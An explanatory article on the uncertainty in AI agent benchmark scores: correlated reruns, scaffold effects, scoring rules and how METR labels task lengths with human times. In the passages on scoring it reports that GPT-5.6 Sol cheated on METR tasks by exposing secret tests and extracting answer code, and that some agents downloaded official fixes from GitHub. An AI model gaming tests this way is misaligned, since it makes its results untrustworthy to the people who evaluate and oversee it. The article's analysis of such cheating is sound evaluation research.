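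If a model attempts each of 200 benchmark tasks eight times and passes half of its attempts, an evaluator who treats all 1,600 runs as independent gets a standard error of √(0.25/1,600), or 1.25 percentage points. But if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.8, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.20 between tasks and 0.05 within them. The variance of the score is then 0.20/200 + 0.05/1,600, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

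| Runs per task | Standard error if runs are independent | Standard error if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 points | 3.54 points |
| 8 | 1.25 points | 3.21 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.16 points |

Running every task eight times instead of once lowers the standard error by only a third of a point. Running 400 tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.5 points, with a quarter as many runs as the eight-run design.

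Repeating the same tasks many times does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. GAIA is a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search, and its hardest level has 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 on each of those questions 64 times, for a total of 1,664 runs. It scored 44.2%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 60%. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 8 points, whereas treating the runs as independent would have given 1.2. The paper includes a formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if they were independent, but the intervals in its results are correctly far wider. The researchers also calculate that if between-task variance is five times within-task variance, 400 runs split evenly over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs split evenly over ten tasks.

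The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across the GAIA tests and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation on GAIA's hardest level, where it passed only 6.6% of its attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high correlation as good reliability. That is true for someone deploying an agent, because the agent does the same thing each time, but it also means that further runs add little to an estimate of the agent's score.

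Correlations also depend on how many tasks lie near the limit of what the model can do. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, deliberately used a mid-range model to expose instability between runs. When one set-up was run five times, 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others, but the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer as a person would.

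The spread between reruns understates the full uncertainty in a score because every run uses the same tasks. In the table of SWE-bench results, Devstral-2's scores on the same 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.1 points at its usual temperature. The standard error of one run is 2.2 points when uncertainty from the choice of tasks is included. When two models are compared on the same test, much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, but the random variation between runs doesn't. Rerunning therefore helps more with a close comparison than with a single model's score.

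### Unanimous runs in METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, a model's runs on a task either all passed or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs. If success depended only on task length and the runs were otherwise independent, this would happen for about 60% of pairs.

The expected figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. Agreement should be rare on tasks near a model's time horizon, because six independent runs with a 50% chance of success all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. But GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks closest in length to its horizon.

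To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial model. Ordinary fitting gives every task of the same difficulty the same probability of success, and then treats each run as a separate toss of a coin with that probability. The beta-binomial adds a step before the tosses. For each pairing of an AI system with a task, it first draws a probability at random from a beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, and all the runs in that set then use the same probability:

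p ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ), where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The average probability is m, which depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. The correlation between runs is ρ. When ρ is close to 0, the draws all fall near m and the runs behave almost independently. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, so the system almost always passes a given task or almost always fails it. For six runs with an average success rate of 50%, the formula gives:

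| Correlation ρ | Share of unanimous sets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 77% |

GPT-5's results near its horizon fit a correlation of about 0.7 between repeated attempts at the same task. This is a rough figure for tasks of similar length. The ρ in Nguyen and Fithian's full model is narrower because the model separately estimates each task's difficulty, which accounts for tasks that are unusually hard for every system. That ρ covers only the remaining agreement between attempts, which can arise when a task happens to suit one system's strengths.

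In the fit, the correlation reduces the weight of repeated runs. By the formula for the effective size of a task family, six runs with a correlation of 0.7 carry as much information as about 1.3 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that wrongly assuming independence mainly makes the data look more informative than they are, and doesn't necessarily put the success curve in the wrong place. METR's bootstrap avoids most of that problem because it draws whole tasks before it draws runs.

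If a model passes half of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, its score has a standard error of 9 points with one run per task. Extra runs would reduce this only slightly. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.7, the standard error falls to 7.8 points with six runs and 7.5 with an unlimited number. With six runs, variation between runs alone contributes a standard error of about 2 points. On a fairly flat success curve, with β at 0.6, an error of 2 points changes the time horizon by about 14%, while the 7.5 points from the choice of tasks change it by about 65%.

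## The same model in a different scaffold, or scored by a different rule

Repeated runs show how much a model's results vary while the software around it stays the same. That software, called the scaffold, also affects the score because it turns the model's text into actions. For example, when fixing a bug, the model writes a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

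The scaffold's designers decide which tools the model can use, what instructions it starts with, whether other copies of the model check its work, and what information it keeps as it works. A long task can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest messages, others replace them with a summary (called compaction), and simple ones end the attempt.

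*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first kept the whole conversation in order, while the second shortened old tool output as the context window filled and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself. With a small window of about 20,000 tokens, the same model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

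A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with how many people need. In September 2026 the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

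The two scaffolds differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from before each move, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

In July, OpenAI staff had complained about the benchmark's scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

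ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs are to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
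| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Using the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points at a lower cost. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so differences of a point or two within the Provider Adapter column may be noise. The gap between the columns is far too large to be noise, and it might have been larger if the Provider Adapter scores had not been so close to 100%.

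ARC Prize reports the two results under separate labels and treats the Standard figure as the one to compare across developers, because every model gets the same minimal interface. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points in a few months. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, so the change of scaffold accounts for about 40% of the apparent progress.

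### Coding agents in different scaffolds

Scaffolds seem to matter less for coding than the ARC-AGI-3 result might suggest, at least when researchers connect each one properly and repeat the runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model only a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add long instructions, automatic compaction, and tools for searching and editing files. Liu and Han also reran every model with nothing changed, to see how much of a difference between scaffolds was due to chance.

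This table gives some of the results on the 45 hardest tasks. Where there are several numbers, each comes from a separate run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No scaffold was best for every model. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the model with nothing changed. Swapping the model changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

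Some pairings did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length and OpenCode doesn't. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

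The scaffold's effect can also change direction with the type of task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, with Anthropic's scaffold and with one that works with any developer's models. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse on tasks from real software and 24 points better on programming-contest problems, so the overall difference was about 1 point. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

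Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed that leaderboard's data on 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for cost and benchmark. By contrast, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model across a range of benchmarks was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

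The HAL data mostly compare benchmark-specific scaffolds with a single general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The gaps may partly reflect how badly that format suits some models. Scores can also depend on how much work went into connecting the scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The controlled comparison is a better guide to production scaffolds on coding tasks, and it suggests that most differences are a few points.

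### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in what AI can do in practice came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR's chart misses this improvement because METR does not test models in those products.

METR had in fact tested them several times. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a researcher there reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

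The researcher then compared the time horizons across METR's bootstrap samples. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. This favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Claude Code and Codex may have needed more tokens than METR first allowed, so the researcher raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. The scoring code had also rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher re-scored those runs by hand.

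The commercial products may have had no advantage partly because their developers design them for people who check in on the work. METR's tasks have no user to do this. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, saw that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The tests make a large difference unlikely for these two models, but they could easily miss a modest one. The researcher thought better prompting might moderately improve the results with Claude Code and Codex, and that GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

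### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scores also depend on what counts as a success, and evaluators must decide many cases that the benchmark's designers did not anticipate. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 attempts that ran out of time had already produced a working fix. Arjmandi counted them as passes, although an earlier plan would have counted every timeout as a failure. When Liu and Han first gave their agents access to the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

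METR (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The model once hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and another time extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with ReAct.

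METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules:

| What METR did with the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The model's attempts are the same in each row, and only the scoring differs.

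Suppose, for example, that a suite has 31 tasks of 12 hours each, and that a model solves 12 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 11. Its pass rate is 39% if cheating counts as failure, 52% if the evaluator drops those tasks and 65% if cheating counts as success. On a flat success curve with β = 0.6, those rates give time horizons of about 6, 14 and 33 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures differ by much more because METR's suite has few long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most important tasks. Counting them as successes removed failures that would have limited the horizon, so the curve extended far past the longest task in the suite.

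Each rule makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, which underestimates a model that could have done the task without the shortcut. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded tasks are the hardest ones. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means, rather than the ability the tasks are meant to test.

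METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which fits the lowest figure best. But a forecaster cannot use that judgement as independent evidence for the trend, because it is partly based on the trend. METR also thinks the instructions in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a different prompt might have changed the horizon even under the same scoring rule.

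### Why more runs do not help

The variance formula for a benchmark score has one term that shrinks with more tasks and another that shrinks with more runs. A poorly chosen scaffold or scoring rule adds a third:

average squared error = b² + σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here b is the gap between the score the evaluator wants to know and the score this scaffold and rule would give over unlimited tasks and runs. Adding tasks (n) or runs per task (T) does not change b². Running Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of its score there, about 70%, but would not show that it scores 79% with mini-SWE-agent.

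Confidence intervals also leave out the effect of the scoring rule. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the time horizon might change with different tasks when cheating counts as failure. Discarding the runs with cheating instead gives an estimate of 71 hours, well outside that interval.

A scaffold that shortened every model's time horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged. But in the results for coding agents, scaffolds help some models and hurt others, so the error does not fully cancel. Scaffolds that improve over time would also make the measured trend steeper. For example, if models alone would give three doublings in two years and better scaffolds added a fourth, the time horizon would appear to double every six months instead of every eight.

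Nobody has good data on how much scaffolds have improved over the years. Gundlach and colleagues looked at a range of scaffolds but could not tell how they had improved. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest problems when run in a year-old release of Claude Code. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model. Both results suggest recent scaffold progress in coding has been small, although a test on 45 tasks could miss a difference of several points.

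METR has not used one scaffold throughout its series. *METR Time Horizons*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that METR tested most models in its original study with the same scaffold but modified it for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR originally built the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview. These changes probably helped the newer models perform closer to their limits, so part of the trend may come from the scaffolds.

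### One fixed scaffold or the best available

The reason to test every model in the same scaffold is that any difference in scores then comes from the models or from luck. This matters when the gaps are small. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a comparison of six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, where all six scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same scaffold. If each developer had chosen its own scaffold, a difference of a few points between scaffolds could have changed the whole ranking.

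ARC Prize's further reason is that it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who wrote the software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run its own programs, and cautioned that the human players had no such tools.

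But a fixed scaffold may still favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards it tests them under conditions that are rare in actual use. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another. If developers increasingly train their models inside their own products, a common scaffold will understate the performance of more models, and by different amounts.

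Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing the scaffold according to the purpose of the evaluation. To predict how a model will perform in use, an evaluator should test it in the scaffold that people will use. To measure the best a model can do, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best result. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work is closer to the second case.

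Taking the best result from several scaffolds introduces the same bias as publishing the best of several runs. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the three scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average. METR avoids this by choosing each model's scaffold on separate tasks, but two models' horizons may then come from different scaffolds.

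Either approach can support a forecast if the forecaster applies it to every model in the trend. A forecaster who wants to use Astra's 99.9% needs earlier scores from a scaffold that also keeps the model's reasoning. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the nearest match, but it comes from the public games, while ARC Prize measured Astra on a semi-private set.

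## How long the tasks take people: the human times behind METR's labels

The scaffold and the scoring rule affect how many tasks a model passes. A time horizon also depends on how long those tasks take people, and METR treats the human times as exact when it fits its curve. If a task takes a skilled person two hours but METR labels it as four, every model that passes it gets credit for a four-hour task.

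### How METR times people

METR times outside contractors on the tasks in HCAST, its largest collection. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors work in the same computer environment as the AI agents and try to reach a target score. Software records their screens and audio so that reviewers can spot cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR pays for up to eight hours per task, with a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other contractors. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the contractors who reached the target.

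For the RE-Bench machine-learning problems, METR drew on the same pool of people but told them to get the best score they could in eight hours. The label is therefore eight hours by design, and the average score is the pass mark. Kwa and colleagues note that these baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and so made the pass mark harder for a model to reach.

An eight-hour label on an RE-Bench task means that roughly half the people who work on it for eight hours reach the pass mark. On an HCAST task, the same label would mean that the people who succeeded typically took eight hours, even if most of those who tried had failed.

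The shortest tasks belong to a third collection, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), whose 66 one-step tasks take between one and 30 seconds. METR staff did these in a web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person answered. The usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself. Three or four people tried each task. METR began with 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person failed.

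The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. At $50 an hour, reportedly the least METR pays programmers, that work would cost about $126,000 before bonuses. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, an average of between three and four successes per timed task.

Some tasks have no valid time, either because nobody made a timed attempt or because nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. In the original suite, researchers did this for 21 HCAST tasks. Somebody had completed each of them at least once, but often it was a METR staff member checking that the task worked, under looser conditions than a baseline requires. Researchers based their estimates partly on those trial runs and partly on the times for similar tasks.

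### Factors of three and four

METR's March 2026 note measured how far individual times stray from a task's true length. It assumes that the errors multiply the true length instead of adding to it, so that a person is as likely to take twice as long as half as long:

recorded time = true length × e^ε

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. This makes the recorded times lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For tasks that several people had completed, METR compared each person's time with the geometric mean for the task and found that ε has a standard deviation of 0.78. It saw no clear sign that the spread differed between long and short tasks.

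On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. The standard deviation for a single attempt is 0.78 on a natural-log scale, and 1.28 × 0.78 is about 1.0, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.0, or about 2.7. METR's statement that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length comes from this calculation.

Averaging several attempts reduces the spread. The logarithm of the geometric mean of n times is the average of their logarithms, so its standard deviation is 0.78/√n. With four successful attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.39, which gives a factor of about 1.6.

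METR tested the researchers' estimates on tasks for which someone had written down an estimate before people completed the task under timed conditions. The standard deviation was 1.05. Since 1.28 × 1.05 is 1.34 and e^1.34 is 3.8, about 80% of estimates fall within four times the true length. For a task that really takes four hours, the figures give these ranges:

| Where the label comes from | Standard deviation of ε | 80% of labels fall between |
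|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 1.5 and 11 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2 and 8 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 2.4 and 6.6 hours |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 1 and 15 hours |

An estimate is about half as informative as one timed attempt, because its variance is nearly twice as large. It could be even less informative for tasks that have only an estimate. These include tasks that every baseliner failed, which researchers may find harder to judge, and METR could test estimates only on tasks that people had completed in a timed attempt.

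These factors describe only random error. In METR's calculation, a task's "true length" is the time around which successful baseliners' times scatter, so the factors don't show whether baseliners are all slow or whether the slowest ones drop out before they finish.

### The choice of average

METR uses the geometric mean because it predicts models' success rates better than the ordinary average does. When times are lognormal, the geometric mean estimates the median time among people who complete the task. The ordinary average estimates how many hours an employer would pay for per task, and a few very slow attempts can raise it a lot.

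METR's January 2026 note, in which Kwa discussed the limits of the method, says that the ordinary average would make the labels about 25% longer. The measured spread predicts nearly the same figure. For n attempts with a standard deviation of σ, the ordinary average exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of about

e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n))

With σ at 0.78 and four attempts, this is 1.26.

If every label rose by 25%, every time horizon would also rise by 25%, or about a third of a doubling. At Kwa and colleagues' 207 days per doubling, the milestone date would come about two months sooner. In practice the shift would not be quite uniform, because both averages are equal for a task with one successful attempt or only an estimate, and long tasks are the most likely to have so little data.

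### What happens to failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of the labels. Just under half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and the people left out probably include many who would have needed the longest.

The eight-hour limit on pay shows how the bias works. Imagine that people's times on a task are lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.78, that everyone would finish eventually, and that everyone who has not finished after eight hours stops. The label then comes only from the people who were fast enough. If μ is the logarithm of the true length, the average logarithm of the successful times is

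μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (log 8 − μ)/σ

In this formula Φ(z) is the share of people who finish in time, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The results are:

| True length | Share who finish within 8 hours | Label from successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

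The longest task takes eight times as long as the shortest, but its label is less than three times the shortest task's label. A model that could do 16-hour tasks would seem to be doing five-hour ones. In practice, the bias may start at shorter tasks, because baseliners often stop well before eight hours. Kwa and colleagues say the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

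Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They say it matters most for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and that it may lead them to underestimate the pace of AI progress. They give two reasons for leaving out the failures. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time on each task would take far more attempts than METR could collect. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or not knowing the field.

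Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, is a compromise. If someone gave up after six hours, it would count the task as taking that person more than six hours. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours and a fourth gives up after six. METR's method gives a label of 2.9 hours, while survival analysis with the same spread of 0.78 gives 3.9 hours. When ErnestScribbler counted failed attempts in a re-analysis of METR's data, the models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

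The method assumes that people who give up would have finished at the same rate as those who kept working. That is reasonable if they quit out of boredom, but if they quit because the task was going badly, they would have needed longer, and even the corrected label is too short. Someone with the wrong expertise might never have finished, but that is little evidence of how long the task takes a qualified person.

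Whether it is right to drop failures depends on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a task that requires guessing. People and models would fail it for the same reason, so those failures belong in any measure of its difficulty. Separating them from failures that don't reflect a task's difficulty would mean going through the recordings.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same curve they fit to the models. It came out at about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes they found for OpenAI's o3 and far below the eight hours one might expect, since METR paid people for up to eight hours. They consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, but the gap does show how much the failures would matter if METR counted them all.

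### Whose time it is

Most of the baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who worked on software tasks had more experience than those in machine learning or cybersecurity. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin objects that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and has been less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are.

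The sample is small, and METR acknowledges in its January note that the tasks with baselines have few of them. The direction of the bias depends on the comparison group. People with this background may be faster than the average programmer, which would make the labels too short for that group, but METR says in the same note that they are slower than engineers at leading AI companies, which makes the labels too long for those engineers. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace a typical employee would therefore correct the labels in the opposite direction from one who wants to know when it could speed up AI research.

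Knowledge of the particular project seems to matter more than general skill. METR gave outside baseliners five problems that its own staff had also fixed while maintaining one of its code repositories. The baseliners took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff, who knew where things were in the code and had seen similar bugs before.

METR also tried three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same five problems. The maintainers graded the results by hand, as if deciding whether to accept a colleague's work. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the baseliners' times would. Five problems and three models are too few to establish this firmly, but the result suggests that METR's time horizons reflect how long tasks take a capable newcomer.

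If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on tasks of every length, a job that takes a newcomer a working month (167 hours) would take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours. Reaching jobs that take a maintainer a month would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 28 months at 207 days each. For a forecaster who has an experienced employee in mind, this delay is much larger than the change from switching averages.

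Some of the time people spend on METR's tasks also goes to things other than the work itself. Researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overall, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. Reading takes up a smaller share of long tasks, so it lengthens the labels of short tasks proportionally more. The SWAA timings exclude reading time by design, so labels below about one minute leave it out and longer ones include it.

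METR responded to such complaints in its January note, saying that the choices were reasonable judgement calls and that consistency mattered most. Task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length should have little effect on the doubling time.

This defence is sound for the trend since 2019 if the error grows only modestly, but it is weaker for any shorter period. ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the doubling time, and outsiders cannot test for it without more data from METR. If stronger baseliners take the harder tasks, the people timed on long tasks are faster than those timed on short ones, and the measured trend is too shallow. METR's arrangements may encourage this, because people had some choice of tasks and earned more on those that suited them.

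### Long tasks that nobody has timed

In the same January note, Kwa passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long these tasks take, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, because models reached them that year. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 50% too long because of overestimated tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were right, about a quarter of the growth between them would come from errors in the labels.

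Five of the current suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more are RE-Bench problems, whose length METR set by design. Labels well above eight hours are unlikely to come from timed attempts, since METR's pay stops at eight hours.

It is unclear whether the long labels are too long or too short on balance. When a few people finished a task and others failed, dropping the failures makes the label too short. But in its March note, METR expects most of the longest labels to be too long. Estimates of task length have large errors, and the longest labels tend to be long partly because of overestimation. A ten-hour task can easily be labeled 25 hours, while a 25-hour task labeled ten hours no longer counts among the longest.

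METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has an appendix on baselining and difficulty estimation. Newsroom America describes the human times for the longest new tasks as estimates. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, after an earlier chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

If time estimates for very long tasks are as noisy as those METR has checked, 80% of the labels for tasks that actually take 160 hours would fall between about 42 and 610 hours.

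## What noisy task lengths do to a success curve: a worked example

Random errors in task length flatten a success curve instead of cancelling out, because labels that are too long and labels that are too short are not equally common at every length. Most suites have many tasks of middling length and few very long ones, so a task labeled eight hours is more likely to be a shorter task with slow baseliners than a longer task with quick ones. On average, tasks with long labels are easier than the labels suggest, and tasks with very short labels are harder. The errors therefore overstate the ability of a strong model that passes the long-labeled tasks and understate the ability of a weak model that fails the short-labeled ones.

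The size of this distortion depends on the kind of noise and on how large the noise is compared with the true range of task lengths.

### Classical and Berkson error

Let x be the natural log of a task's true length, w the log of its label, and u random noise with an average of zero. Statisticians distinguish two cases:

classical error: w = x + u, with u unrelated to the true length

Berkson error: x = w + u, with u unrelated to the label

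A timed attempt has classical error because its noise multiplies the true length and so adds to the log. This added noise makes the labels more spread out than the true lengths.

Berkson error arises when someone assigns one standard value to a whole group. In an example from *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, people with no radon reading of their own were assigned the average for their area. Their true exposures varied around that average, so the recorded values were less spread out than the true ones. METR's eight-hour labels for the five RE-Bench problems are similar, since the true lengths presumably vary around that figure.

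In their course notes *Introduction and Outline*, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) suggest asking whether a researcher can measure the quantity directly and repeat the measurement. If so, the error is probably classical. If the researcher can only assign a nominal value, it is probably Berkson. They warn that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice and that some data contain both.

In either case, the simple theory requires that the noise carry no information about the outcome beyond what the true length gives. Task labels could violate this assumption. If a task has confusing instructions, baseliners may take longer and AI models may also fail more often, so labels that are too long would be associated with failure. Carroll and Ruppert point out that nobody can test the assumption without some data on the true values. The calculations for the invented suite rely on it.

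### Why noise flattens a straight line

Suppose the true log lengths have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in the labels that comes from real differences between tasks:

λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

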